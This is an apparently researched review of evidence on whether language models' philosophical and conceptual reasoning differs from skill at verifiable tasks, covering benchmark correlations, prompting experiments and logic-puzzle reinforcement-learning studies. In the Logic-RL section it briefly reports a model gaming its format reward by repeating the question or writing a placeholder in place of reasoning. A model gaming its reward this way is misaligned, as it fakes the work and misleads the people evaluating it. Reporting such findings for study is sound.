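The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) combines many benchmarks into one measure of general capability, on a scale where the original Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150. In Epoch AI's data of 1 September 2026, Fable 5 scores 162.5 and Opus 5 scores 161.6, with 90 per cent intervals of roughly three points either way. Gemini 3.6 Flash, at 154.1, is slightly behind Google's older Gemini 3.1 Pro and 3.5 Flash. These models are nearly level in general capability, so it isn't surprising if they rank differently on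 another test.

Fable 5 also refused some of the questions in the index, and Cooper and colleagues used Opus 5's answers for those questions. This substitution should have brought the two models' scores closer together, so it probably doesn't explain why Opus 5 scored higher.

### LMCA against general capability

The 2025 results allow a more systematic check because they include a ranking error for each model version. Of the ranked models, 28 have an exact match in Epoch AI's table. This count excludes open models that the researchers ran in compressed form, because compression can change a model's ability.

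Across the 28 models, the correlation between ECI and ranking error is −0.84. It is negative because a lower error is better. The straight line that fits the data best is:

**predicted ranking error = 0.128 − 0.0028 × (ECI − 136.9)**

This line accounts for about 70 per cent of the variation in ranking error. A negative residual means the model's actual error is below the predicted one, so it judges objections better than its general capability would suggest. The table shows eight of the 28 models.

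| Model | ECI | Ranking error, with 95% interval | Predicted error | Residual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 150.0 | 0.080 ± 0.016 | 0.092 | −0.012 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 144.4 | 0.090 ± 0.017 | 0.107 | −0.017 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (October 2024) | 134.3 | 0.103 ± 0.017 | 0.136 | −0.033 |
| GPT-5 mini | 145.9 | 0.103 ± 0.021 | 0.103 | 0.000 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (June 2025) | 145.8 | 0.115 ± 0.017 | 0.103 | +0.012 |
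| GPT-5 nano | 141.1 | 0.152 ± 0.021 | 0.117 | +0.035 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 117.5 | 0.168 ± 0.021 | 0.182 | −0.014 |
| GPT-4.1 nano | 130.9 | 0.173 ± 0.023 | 0.145 | +0.028 |

The wide spread of release dates does not seem to explain this correlation. Models released years apart differ on almost any test, which can inflate a correlation, but this one is −0.90 even among the 19 models that companies released in 2025. It falls to −0.70 among the 13 models with an ECI above 140, which are closer together in general capability. The line also fits badly at the bottom of the scale, where it predicts that Claude 3 Haiku should do worse than random ratings.

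Most of the residuals could be noise. For 23 of the 28 models, the residual is smaller than the margin of error on the LMCA result. The ECI values are uncertain too, and an error of three points in a model's ECI would change its predicted ranking error by about 0.008. Given both kinds of uncertainty, only Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5 nano clearly stand out.

GPT-5 nano's poor result depends on how one scores the ratings. Cooper and colleagues also ranked models on the measure that combines all the scores, where GPT-5 nano finishes slightly ahead of Gemini 2.5 Pro and o1, an OpenAI reasoning model. Claude 3.5 Sonnet does well on both measures. It judged objections about as well as GPT-5 mini, although its ECI is almost 12 points lower. At their recent pace, the best models take about ten months to gain that many points.

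Claude 3.5 Sonnet's average error on the combined measure fell from 0.357 in the June 2024 version to 0.290 in the October version, while its ECI rose by only about 4 points. Judging by the difference between GPT-4o and GPT-5, a rise of that size would usually reduce the error by about 0.03, half the actual improvement. This could be a selective gain. But the October version's ECI is uncertain enough that general improvement could explain almost all of the reduction, and the combined measure also rewards a model for adjusting how generous its ratings are.

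The residuals also differ by company. On average, errors were about 0.013 lower than predicted for the eight Claude models and about 0.012 higher for the eight models from Google and Mistral. Anthropic may train its models in a way that helps them judge arguments. But the same pattern would appear if Claude models were relatively weak at the mathematics and programming that count towards the ECI, since that would lower their predicted performance on LMCA. The choice of objections could also matter, because the researchers picked some of them for being hard for particular automated judges.

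If Anthropic's training is the cause, the effect is modest. An error of 0.013 corresponds to about 5 points on the ECI, or four months of progress at the frontier.

### Near-perfect scores in decision theory

Fable 5 answers 98 per cent of DTBench's capability questions correctly, while the best LMCA scores are well below their ceiling. Models might therefore seem to have mastered one narrow philosophical skill separately from the wider ability to judge arguments.

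They may simply have found DTBench easier. Epoch AI relates general capability to benchmark scores with logistic curves, which are S-shaped, and each benchmark has its own difficulty and steepness. In a simple version:

**expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−*a* × (capability − difficulty)))**

Here *a* sets the steepness of the curve. Suppose two invented tests both have a steepness of 0.3, with difficulties of 147 and 156. A model with a capability of 150 would score about 71 per cent on the first and 14 per cent on the second. A model with a capability of 160 would score about 98 and 77 per cent. The first test would then be nearly saturated and the second would not, even though a single ability determines both scores.

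Better evidence that the skills are separate would be one model beating another at decision theory but losing to it at judging objections, both by margins too large to be noise. DTBench is no longer much use for finding such a reversal among the leading models, because their scores on it have so little room left to differ.

The comparison would also be hard to interpret, because DTBench has determinate answers and LMCA depends on expert judgement. Separating philosophy from other conceptual reasoning would require comparing, for example, scores on objections in ethics with scores on objections in politics. LMCA contains both, but the 2025 rankings combine them.

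Cooper and colleagues cite METR's observations about agents from its *Frontier Risk Report* of February to March 2026. These observations concern the other boundary, between judgement and skill at verifiable tasks. The agents show poor judgement but are reported to be strong on easily checked problems, which is an uneven profile compared with people. Models can have this uneven profile and still improve on both kinds of task together.

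### A common factor in benchmark scores

The correlation between LMCA and general capability is typical of benchmarks. Epoch AI compared 15 benchmarks using rank correlations, which depend only on the order of the models. The median correlation was 0.79 for two benchmarks in the same category, such as mathematics or coding, and 0.68 for two in different categories. Another Epoch AI page reverses these two figures. Either way, a model's score on a mathematics benchmark predicts its coding performance nearly as well as it predicts its performance on another mathematics benchmark.

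The same 15 benchmarks had a median rank correlation of 0.90 with the ECI, partly because their scores go into the index. LMCA's 2025 ranking has a rank correlation of 0.86 with the ECI, so LMCA behaves much like an ordinary benchmark despite its unusual subject.

Statisticians often look for a common factor with principal component analysis. A researcher puts the scores in a table, with a row for each model and a column for each benchmark, then standardises the columns and finds the weighted sum of them that accounts for the most variation between models. This sum serves as an estimate of general capability. If scores on a new benchmark correlate highly with it, the benchmark adds little information about which existing models are better.

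A benchmark can correlate highly with others and still measure something distinct. For example, a test of philosophy and a test of programming could measure entirely different skills that companies happen to improve at the same time. A low correlation can also be misleading, since a noisy or badly designed test will correlate weakly with everything.

### From correlation to intervention

When a company releases a better model, it has usually changed many things at once. The new model may be larger, with more training data and more reinforcement learning, and its developers will have worked on whatever customers complained about. All of these changes can raise scores in both philosophy and programming. The correlation between those scores reflects the combined effect of the changes companies chose to make, and few companies have been trying to improve philosophy on its own.

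Similarly, richer cities tend to have both more dentists and more concert halls, but building a concert hall does not bring in dentists. Training a model only on expert ratings of philosophical objections is a change that hardly occurs among the 28 models, so the correlation across them gives little indication of how far the improvement would spread. Training Qwen as a judge was a change of this kind.

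The prediction could also fail if the correlation were weak. Suppose LMCA correlated only weakly with general capability because existing models varied in philosophical ability mainly by how much philosophy they had been trained on. A new training method that taught models to check every step of an argument could still improve their programming as much as their philosophy.

Comparisons across models are still needed to calculate a selective gain, because they show how the two scores usually relate. In the 2025 data, models that score 5 points higher on ECI tend to have a ranking error about 0.014 lower. A team whose training raised ECI by 5 points and cut the error by 0.030 could therefore claim a selective gain of 0.016. That is about as large as the typical residual among the 28 models, so it would not stand out in a comparison between different companies' models.

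The team could detect a smaller gain by testing one model on the same objections before and after training. Much of the uncertainty in an LMCA result comes from which positions happen to be in the dataset, and this uncertainty largely cancels out when both versions rate the same ones.

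## Prompting experiments

Prompting is the easiest way to intervene on a model. Because the weights stay the same, any difference in scores comes from the prompt or from chance. If an instruction to reason at length helped with mathematics but not with philosophy, the two would seem to depend on partly different abilities. An instruction to reason like a philosopher might help with philosophy alone or with every subject.

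### Where written reasoning helps

The largest survey of chain-of-thought prompting, *To CoT or not to CoT?* (Sprague, Yin et al., 2024), searched 4,642 papers from three conferences and found 110 that compared a step-by-step prompt with a request for an immediate answer. These papers contained 1,218 comparisons. Writing out the reasoning raised scores by an average of 14.2 points on symbolic tasks, such as finding the shortest path through a graph, 12.3 points in mathematics and 6.9 in logic. On all other tasks, the average score was 56.8 with a chain of thought and 56.1 without.

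The team then tested 14 models on 20 datasets and saw the same pattern. Gains reached 66.9 per cent on a set of school mathematics problems but were small or absent on common-sense questions and the American law school admission test. On MMLU, an exam that covers many academic subjects, up to 95 per cent of the gain came from questions where the question or the model's answer contained an equals sign.

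To find out why, Sprague and colleagues separated planning from execution. In one of their problems, Courtney counts 48 people and Kelly thinks this overstates the number by 20 per cent. Planning means working out that 48 is 1.2 times the true number, and execution means doing the division. The models wrote each plan as a short program, then either answered at once, worked through the program step by step, or had software run it. Most of the benefit came from working through the steps, and little from having a plan. The software usually carried out the steps better than the models did.

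If chains of thought mainly help a model keep track of a calculation, they should help less with philosophy. An objection to an argument seldom requires much calculation, and the hard part is often seeing which premise it attacks. Claude Opus 4 misjudged the objection about Aunt Dahlia's beliefs despite writing out its reasoning.

However, few of the non-mathematical questions in the survey were conceptual. One asks where on a river you can hold a cup upright to catch water on a sunny day. That question has an accepted answer, even though no formula gives it. Chains of thought helped on a set of ethics questions within MMLU, but each of those asks about two separate cases, so the models may have improved at combining two answers rather than at ethics. Chains of thought also helped 10 of the 14 models on a dataset of questions that need several steps of ordinary reasoning. A long philosophical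 argument has several steps too, so the survey doesn't rule out that chains of thought help with philosophy.

### Extended thinking on philosophical objections

Since that survey, companies have trained models to write much longer chains of thought, which they call "thinking", before answering. Cooper and colleagues tested whether this helps models judge the objections in LMCA. In six of their comparisons, they ran the same model with thinking off and on. The table gives the ranking errors with 95 per cent intervals, and a negative change means thinking helped.

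| Model | Without thinking | With thinking | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 0.090 ± 0.017 | 0.086 ± 0.018 | −0.004 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 0.099 ± 0.017 | 0.094 ± 0.018 | −0.005 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.098 ± 0.016 | 0.112 ± 0.021 | +0.014 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.111 ± 0.019 | 0.111 ± 0.019 | 0.000 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.112 ± 0.020 | 0.118 ± 0.018 | +0.006 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 0.146 ± 0.022 | 0.135 ± 0.021 | −0.011 |

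The changes average zero, and the largest was a decline. Four more comparisons, each between two Qwen models or two Mistral models, are less informative because the thinking version has different weights from the non-thinking one. The thinking version did better in three of the four, by 0.001 to 0.015.

These intervals apply to each score separately. Both runs rated the same objections, so an interval for the change between them would probably be narrower, and thinking could have a small effect that the table doesn't show. However, the table shows no gains comparable to those in mathematics.

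Cooper and colleagues believe that longer reasoning can improve the ratings, although thinking did not. Their best guess is that thinking did not help because companies train it mainly on mathematics and coding, and this training does not carry over to conceptual questions. If so, a model can become much better at reasoning about verifiable tasks while its judgement of arguments stays about the same.

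Another possible explanation is that most of the objections don't need more than a few paragraphs of thought. The prompt included an instruction to think step by step before giving a rating, so every model wrote out some reasoning even with thinking turned off. The experiment therefore compared some reasoning with more reasoning.

The researchers also noticed that putting examples in the prompt could make models reason much more thoroughly and avoid some mistakes like the one about Aunt Dahlia. This suggests that the standard prompt did not bring out all of the models' ability to judge arguments.

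### Ratings with no written reasoning

A later experiment by the same research programme removed the written reasoning altogether. *Training a Conceptual Reasoning Judge* aimed to have a model rate an objection immediately, in a single pass. Single-pass ratings take less compute, and they can be trained directly on experts' scores. Training a chain of thought in the same way would have required experts to write out good reasoning for every objection.

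Before any training, the team compared the two methods on two models:

| Model | Single-pass error | Written-out error | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.6-27B | 0.1082 | 0.0997 | 8% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.0651 | 0.0501 | 23% |

The written-out ratings are averages of three attempts. The researchers took Qwen's single-pass ratings from its digit probabilities. Anthropic doesn't provide these probabilities for Opus 4.8, so the researchers turned off extended thinking, asked for a rating from 0 to 99 and averaged eight answers. The Opus figure is therefore an approximation. They report no intervals for this small test.

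Newer models might benefit more from reasoning about arguments. Thinking reduced Opus 4.1's error by about 4 per cent, while written reasoning reduced Opus 4.8's by 23 per cent. Anthropic may have improved how its models reason about conceptual questions between the two versions, or training on verifiable tasks may have begun to carry over to such questions.

But the two experiments measured different things. Opus 4.1 already wrote out some reasoning with thinking off, whereas Opus 4.8 went from no written reasoning to a full chain of thought. If the first few paragraphs of reasoning bring most of the benefit, the same model could gain a lot in the second experiment and almost nothing in the first. To settle this, researchers would need to test old and new models on the same objections, with each model under three conditions: no written reasoning, a few paragraphs of it, and extended thinking.

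Qwen's small gain is easier to interpret. The model judged objections almost as well without writing out any reasoning as it did with a full chain of thought, which would be unusual on multi-step mathematics problems.

### Other kinds of argument

Results on a wider range of arguments are mixed, and reasoning at length sometimes makes models perform worse. *ArgBench* (Ajjour, Quensel and colleagues, 2026) turned 33 existing datasets into 46 tasks about arguments and tested 11 models on them. Each model received the instructions alone, with four examples, or with a request to think step by step.

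The two groups of tasks closest to philosophy are argument quality and argument reasoning. For argument quality, a model might choose the better of two arguments or rate an argument's quality as low, medium or high. For argument reasoning, it might name a fallacy or pick the unstated assumption that connects a reason to a claim. Scores run from 0 to 1, and higher is better.

| Model | Quality, instructions alone | Quality, step by step | Reasoning, instructions alone | Reasoning, step by step |
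|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 0.440 | 0.436 | 0.556 | 0.465 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.419 | 0.439 | 0.524 | 0.396 |
| Qwen3 32B | 0.394 | 0.430 | 0.484 | 0.358 |
| Mistral 22B | 0.335 | 0.353 | 0.345 | 0.430 |

Thinking step by step improved judgements of quality in nine of the 11 models, usually by a few hundredths. This agrees with the small gain for Qwen 3.6 on LMCA, which also tests argument quality. But seven of the 11 models got worse at argument reasoning, including GPT-4.1, the best model in the study.

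Some of these losses have little to do with judgement. Ajjour and colleagues found that Qwen3 32B left its reasoning unfinished in 78 per cent of the argument reasoning cases, and that models often failed to follow the instructions. A model that understands a fallacy but never names it gets no credit. Emotional language also caused mistakes, and these may be closer to a real weakness in reasoning. The study doesn't include the strongest models of 2026, which may be less likely to fail to finish a long chain of thought.

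For most of the larger models, examples helped more than step-by-step reasoning. Four examples raised GPT-4.1's average across all tasks from 0.597 to 0.633, while asking it to think step by step lowered the average to 0.577. Examples can show a model what the people who labelled the data meant by "high quality", which it could hardly work out by thinking longer. Where there is no ground truth, much of what looks like better reasoning may be the model learning the labellers' standards.

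### The Counterexample Game

A prompt can also impose a method that philosophers use. In Plato's *Republic*, Cephalus suggests that justice consists in paying one's debts. Socrates asks about a man who lent you a weapon while sane and wants it back now that he has gone mad. Since it would not be just to return it, the definition needs repair. Drucker and Mahowald (2026), in *The Counterexample Game*, had models repeat this procedure many times:

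1. Drucker, a philosopher, wrote a short definition of each of 20 concepts, such as "friend", "game" and "to lie".
2. A model described a realistic case that the definition got wrong, because it either included something it shouldn't or left out something it should include.
3. Another copy of the model, or a different model, revised the definition to deal with the case. The instructions ruled out changing the concept, making the definition trivial or merely listing exceptions.
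4. The next model attacked the revised definition, and so on.

One starting definition was that a game is an activity done for fun. A model replied with a stressed professional poker player who isn't enjoying himself but is still playing a game. This is a good counterexample, and every judge accepted it. To attack a definition of "neighbour" that required living close by, another model described a rural family whose nearest neighbour lives two miles away. All the judges rejected this, because two miles can count as close in the countryside.

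Claude Opus 4.5 played both roles for 10 rounds, in six separate chains for each concept. Drucker, Mahowald and three philosophy graduate students then judged 60 of its counterexamples from the early rounds, as did Opus. On average, the people considered 32 per cent valid, while Opus accepted 60 per cent. Opus accepted the counterexample in 96 of the 108 cases where it disagreed with a person.

Opus claimed, for instance, that children's make-believe without fixed rules is a game, but four of the five people denied this. Part of its argument was that developmental psychologists and game theorists classify make-believe as a game. An objection would get no credit in LMCA for an appeal to authority like this.

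Opus was lenient, but it could to some extent tell better counterexamples from worse ones. Drucker and Mahowald measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when two judges agree only as often as chance would predict and 1 when they always agree. Kappa ranged from 0.23 to 0.46 between Opus and each person, and from 0.10 to 0.38 between pairs of people, so Opus agreed with people about as well as people agreed with each other. LMCA's ranking error would not detect this kind of leniency.

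Repeating the procedure brought little improvement. In a longer version, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.0 Flash took turns at random for 50 rounds, and the average definition grew from 11 words to 95. Opus, the judge, rated the definitions as slightly more accurate after the first two rounds but found no further improvement. The share of counterexamples it judged valid fell from 48 to 9 per cent. When Opus took every turn itself, the share fell from 69 per cent for the first counterexample to between 17 and 30 per cent in the second half of the chain.

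Valid counterexamples should become rarer if the definitions are improving, because there is less left to criticise. But accuracy stopped rising early, and the definitions turned into lists of special cases. Some also repeatedly added and dropped the same requirements. In a typical chain on "expert", the requirement that an expert understand the principles of a field appeared and disappeared about four times. Showing the models all the earlier rounds did not improve their counterexamples.

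One likely cause is that the model repairing the definition had to respond to every counterexample, including bad ones. A programmer who receives a false bug report can run the program and see that it works. Here a second model would have to filter out the bad counterexamples, and Opus would accept about twice as many as the human judges did. Having a model criticise and revise its own work may therefore help more with verifiable tasks than with philosophy.

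The experiment doesn't test this directly, since the models did not play a similar game with programs. People didn't play under the same conditions either, and they might also have run out of good ideas after two rounds. Opus's accuracy ratings could also partly explain the plateau, because they would level off if Opus missed subtle improvements in the definitions.

### A Socratic prompt for science

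The reverse experiment applies a philosophical technique to other subjects. *Towards Philosophical Reasoning with Agentic LLMs* (2025) describes a system prompt, a standing instruction for a whole conversation, designed to help scientists. It tells a model to define its terms, draw analogies, eliminate hypotheses and use other Socratic techniques. The reported score is 97.15 per cent on a general benchmark, without fine-tuning or external tools. If the prompt were responsible for that score, it would be a good example of a philosophical technique with broad benefits.

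It is unclear which benchmark this was. The preprint's abstract names the "ARC Challenge dataset", which usually means a set of multiple-choice science questions, and calls the score state of the art. The abstract of the journal version of *Towards Philosophical Reasoning with Agentic LLMs* instead names the abstraction and reasoning corpus, an unrelated set of visual puzzles, and drops the state-of-the-art claim. The science questions seem more likely, given the prompt's purpose.

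The more serious problem is that neither abstract reports the same model's score without the Socratic prompt. A strong model might score nearly as well with an ordinary prompt. Sprague and colleagues found that step-by-step reasoning made little or no difference on the science questions, so there is no particular reason to credit the Socratic prompt for those scores. Experts did judge the Socratic answers deeper and clearer than conventional ones. This is some evidence of a benefit, although a prompt that asks for definitions and analogies will naturally produce answers that look more thoughtful.

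### From prompts to training

Together, these experiments moderately support the view that conceptual reasoning is distinct from skill at verifiable tasks. Writing out their reasoning has made models much better at mathematics, but the gains in judging arguments have mostly been small or inconsistent, with Opus 4.8 as a possible exception. The tests may explain part of this difference, because noise in expert ratings limits how much a score can improve, while mathematics answers are either right or wrong.

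Prompting experiments provide almost no evidence about whether philosophy is separate from other conceptual reasoning, since neither LMCA's published comparisons nor ArgBench's give separate results for philosophy. A better experiment would test the same instruction on objections in ethics, objections to policies and mathematics problems. If ratings improved in ethics but not in policy, the instruction would have produced a gain specific to philosophy.

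Even then, the result would not predict what happens in training. Thinking did little to improve LMCA scores in 2025, but the models had probably learned to think mainly by solving mathematics and coding problems. Models that had learned to think by judging philosophical arguments might score much higher, and the improvement might or might not extend to other subjects.

Training can also change how a model handles unrelated inputs. A model trained to look for counterexamples to definitions might start looking for them elsewhere too, including in the code it writes, where an unusual input that makes a program fail is a counterexample to the claim that the program works. A prompting experiment that used only definitions would not show this.

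## Experiments that train on logic puzzles and mathematics

Only a training experiment can show whether a model that learns to reason about one subject gets better at others. Logic puzzles are a convenient starting point because philosophy departments teach logic, and it is one of the few parts of philosophy in which a program can check the answers. Researchers can therefore use reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). If a few thousand puzzles were enough to make a model better at mathematics, training on philosophical arguments might improve its reasoning in other subjects just as easily.

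### Knights and knaves

Xie, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *Logic-RL*, trained a small model on puzzles about an island where knights always tell the truth and knaves always lie. In one puzzle, Zoey says that Oliver is not a knight. Oliver says that he is a knight if and only if Zoey is a knave. The solution runs as follows:

1. Suppose Zoey is a knight. Then she is telling the truth, and Oliver is a knave.
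2. Oliver's statement connects two claims, that he is a knight and that Zoey is a knave. Both would now be false, and an "if and only if" statement is true when both sides are false. A knave would have told the truth, which is impossible.
3. So Zoey is a knave. Her statement is false, which makes Oliver a knight.
4. Both sides of Oliver's statement are now true, so the statement is true, as a knight's must be.

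A program can generate any number of these puzzles, make them harder by adding people, and check the answers. Xie and colleagues used fewer than 5,000, with three to seven people in each. Their model was Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct-1M, which has about seven billion weights. It made eight attempts at each puzzle, and a program scored every attempt by two rules:

- **Format:** +1 if the reasoning and the answer were in the required places, −1 if not.
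- **Answer:** +2 for a completely correct answer, −1.5 for one that did not fully match the solution, −2 if the program could find no answer.

The researchers had to revise the format rule several times because earlier versions let the model earn rewards without reasoning. For instance, the model repeated the question or wrote "thinking process here" in place of its reasoning.

Training then made the tokens (words or parts of words) in high-scoring attempts more likely. The algorithm was a modified version of one called REINFORCE++, with a penalty borrowed from a related algorithm, GRPO. For a single token, GRPO maximises:

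**min(ρ × A, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) × A) − β × KL**

*A*, the advantage, is how much better the attempt scored than expected. *ρ* is the token's current probability divided by its probability when the model wrote the attempt. If the advantage is positive, the first term grows as the token becomes more likely. Clipping stops this growth once *ρ* reaches 1 + *ε*, so that one lucky attempt can't change the model much.

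The last term penalizes the model for drifting from the original. Xie and colleagues estimate it as *r* − log *r* − 1, where *r* is the original model's probability for the token divided by the current model's. The estimate is 0 when the two probabilities are equal and about 0.31 when training has halved the probability. They set *β* to 0.001, which left the model fairly free to change.

The model's average accuracy on the puzzles rose from 19 to 89 per cent. On puzzles with eight people, which were not in the training data, it rose from 1 to 67 per cent. Its answers grew from about 500 to 2,000 tokens, and the model more often checked its conclusions or tried a second possibility.

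Xie and colleagues also report relative gains of 125 per cent on AIME and 38 per cent on AMC, two American mathematics competitions for school students. Their plots start at 4 AIME problems and 29 AMC problems solved, so the model finished at about 9 and 40. They don't state how many problems they tested it on. If they used all 120 AIME problems from 2021 to 2024, accuracy on AIME rose from about 3 to 7.5 per cent. If they used a common set of 83 AMC problems, accuracy on AMC rose from about 35 to 48 per cent.

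Five extra AIME problems is not a large gain. At successive points in training, the model solved 4, 3, 6, 6, 8 and 10 AIME problems before the reported 9, so chance could easily change the count by one or two. The AMC gain is larger, and the two scores rose together.

Even if both gains are real, they show skill transferring from logic puzzles to competition problems, and both have right answers that can be checked. Xie and colleagues warn that their dataset was small and that the results might not extend to mathematics and programming on a realistic scale.

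### Results by type of puzzle

Wong, Deng and colleagues (2025) compared seven kinds of puzzle in *LogicPuzzleRL*. The puzzles were sudoku, magic squares, knights and knaves, nonograms (grids in which number clues reveal a picture), cryptarithms (sums with letters in place of digits), zebra puzzles (matching people to houses and nationalities from clues) and questions about whether a network is connected. They trained one model on each kind and another on all seven, then gave every model seven mathematics tests. The table shows the average score and the scores on two of the tests, in per cent.

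| Training puzzles | Average of seven tests | Change in points | Gaokao 2024 | Minerva-MATH |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 44.51 | | 32.97 | 26.47 |
| Sudoku | 44.89 | +0.38 | 38.46 | 24.26 |
| Nonograms | 46.82 | +2.31 | 43.96 | 23.53 |
| Cryptarithms | 44.98 | +0.47 | 30.77 | 22.43 |
| Magic squares | 45.16 | +0.65 | 35.16 | 21.32 |
| Zebra puzzles | 43.95 | −0.56 | 31.87 | 23.53 |
| Networks | 45.26 | +0.75 | 31.87 | 25.00 |
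| Knights and knaves | 45.75 | +1.24 | 39.56 | 23.16 |
| All seven | 48.17 | +3.66 | 47.25 | 24.26 |

Training on zebra puzzles lowered the average slightly. Every kind of training lowered the score on Minerva-MATH, by 1.5 to 5 points, and none raised the score on OlympiadBench. The gains came mostly on problems of medium difficulty, with little or no improvement on the easiest and hardest.

Wong and colleagues conclude that puzzles teach reasoning routines that carry over to mathematics. Their best result, from training on all seven puzzles, is weaker evidence for this than the average score suggests. More than half of the gain in that average comes from one test, the Chinese university entrance exam Gaokao. The rise on AIME 2024, from 13 to 20 per cent, amounts to two more problems solved out of 30.

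The training run on knights and knaves puzzles is the closest to a repeat of the experiment in *Logic-RL*. The model also solved two more AIME problems, but its AMC score did not change.

### Test problems that the model had seen

A model can do well on an old exam from memory, because developers pretrain on web text, where competition problems often appear with their solutions. In *Reasoning or Memorization?*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested for memorization by giving models only the first 60 per cent of each problem and counting how often they reproduced the rest word for word.

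| Test | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 54.6% | 21.2% | 3.8% |
| AMC | 42.2% | 33.7% | 0% |
| AIME 2024 | 20.0% | 13.3% | 0% |
| AIME 2025 | 0% | 0% | 0% |

A model can't reproduce a third of a set of problems word for word just by reasoning well. Qwen2.5-7B is closely related to the model in *Logic-RL*, and the AMC and AIME 2024 problems come from the same competitions that Xie and colleagues used. The tests in *Logic-RL* therefore probably included problems the model had already seen.

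Memorization alone doesn't explain the improvement, since the model had memorized the same solutions before it trained on any puzzles. Training would also have to make those solutions easier to retrieve, which might happen if, for instance, a model that has learned to write longer answers is more likely to reach a solution it has memorized. This doubt doesn't apply to the gains on the puzzles themselves, because a program generated the puzzles. Testing on AIME 2025 would have reduced the doubt about the mathematics too, but that exam didn't take place until the month when Xie and colleagues published.

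### Rewards that contain no information

In *Spurious Rewards* (2025), Shao and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with random rewards. According to *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of the debate, the model's accuracy on MATH-500 rose by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 points when the rewards were correct. The gains largely vanished on AIME 2025, and Meta's Llama and the open model OLMo2 improved little or got worse.

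Random rewards push a token's probability down as often as up, so without clipping their effects should cancel out. Clipping can upset this balance. Once a token's probability has risen past the upper limit, clipping blocks further pushes upwards but still allows pushes downwards, and the opposite happens at the lower limit. Wu and colleagues give the example of a token with a probability of 0.85. If *ε* is 0.2, its upper limit is 0.85 × 1.2 = 1.02. A probability can't exceed 1, so only the lower limit has any effect, and on balance training raises the token's probability. A token with a probability of 0.5 has limits of 0.4 and 0.6, and the pushes roughly cancel. Random rewards therefore strengthen what the model was already confident about, which may include memorised answers.

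The explanation remains disputed. Shao and colleagues thought that clipping strengthened Qwen's habit of reasoning in the style of computer code, which helps it with mathematics. Wu and colleagues attribute the gains to memorisation, and *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) investigates how such training triggers recall of memorised answers. According to another account in the review, the bias from clipping is too small to matter, and strong models from other families also benefit. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) suggests that random rewards mainly change how varied a model's outputs are.

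Wu and colleagues generated long arithmetic expressions that no model could have seen, to rule out memorization. On these expressions, correct rewards steadily improved Qwen2.5-Math-7B's performance, random rewards produced no reliable gain, and inverted rewards made performance collapse.

The rewards in *Logic-RL* contained information about the puzzles, but that information may not be what improved the model's mathematics. The model may have done better on AMC because training of any kind made it write longer, tidier answers. Xie and colleagues report no run with random rewards, which would test this. This explanation is less likely for their model than for Shao's, because theirs had already gone through instruction tuning, which teaches a model to answer in the expected form. Wu and colleagues found only marginal gains from RLVR when they started from the instruction-tuned version of Qwen2.5-Math.

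### Later puzzle experiments

Several groups have since trained on puzzles and tested on mathematics. *ReSyn* (2026) trained a model on many kinds of automatically generated task instead of one, and the model improved on general reasoning tests and two mathematics tests. But the model was again Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and one of the tests was AIME 2024, so the doubt about memorised problems remains.

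*When RL Suppresses Its Own Vocabulary* (2026) criticises *Logic-RL* and *LogicPuzzleRL* for using tests that were too easy and for scoring mainly a model's first answer. It describes a seven-billion-parameter model that trained only on puzzles after pretraining, first by imitating worked solutions and then by reinforcement learning. With 32 attempts at each problem in OlymMATH-Hard, a difficult olympiad set, the share of problems that the model solved at least once rose from 16 to 36 per cent. This is the strongest result so far for transfer from puzzles to mathematics, though the imitation stage may account for much of the gain.

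In *SAT-RL*, Sun and Meel (2026) taught models to translate logic puzzles into formal constraints and pass these to a program that solves them. They report that the models improved substantially on unfamiliar kinds of logic task as well as on the kind they had trained on.

These experiments use different puzzles, methods and tests from *Logic-RL*, so they can't confirm its figures. Together with *LogicPuzzleRL*, the mathematics results make it likely that training on puzzles improves performance in mathematics, but the size of the improvement varies a great deal with the puzzles and the test.

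### From mathematics to other subjects

Philosophy differs from mathematics more than logic puzzles do. Two 2025 studies trained models on mathematics and tested them on a wider range of subjects, and their results differed.

In *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, Huan, Li and colleagues (2025) trained two copies of Qwen3-14B that had only been through pretraining. They trained one with RLVR, using only the correct answers to mathematics problems. They trained the other with supervised fine-tuning to imitate a larger model's written solutions to the same problems. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

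| Test | Before training | After supervised fine-tuning | After RLVR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics (average of four) | 27.7 | 49.8 | 53.8 |
| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 42.6 | 55.9 | 57.7 |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 29.7 | 21.9 | 40.6 |
| ACPBench (planning) | 10.7 | 68.6 | 65.4 |
| HeadQA (medical exams) | 37.6 | 34.8 | 40.2 |
| CoQA (questions about a text) | 10.0 | 1.7 | 28.2 |
| MC-TACO (common sense about time) | 67.7 | 38.2 | 74.0 |
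| IFEval (following instructions) | 69.2 | 42.3 | 70.0 |
| HaluEval (detecting false content) | 35.7 | 2.3 | 40.7 |

After RLVR, the model did better on every kind of task tested. Huan and colleagues report that its average relative gain on other kinds of reasoning was 80 per cent as large as its average relative gain in mathematics. For tasks that need little reasoning, the figure was 29 per cent.

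These averages depend heavily on two tests, ACPBench and CoQA, which each account for nearly nine-tenths of the gain in their group. Relative gains are largest where a model's starting score is very low, and a model fresh from pretraining often fails such tests because it doesn't answer in the expected form. Both kinds of training raised the ACPBench score from 11 to more than 65 per cent, which looks more like the model learning how to format its answers than learning to plan. The gains in science and programming are harder to dismiss, but those are verifiable tasks.

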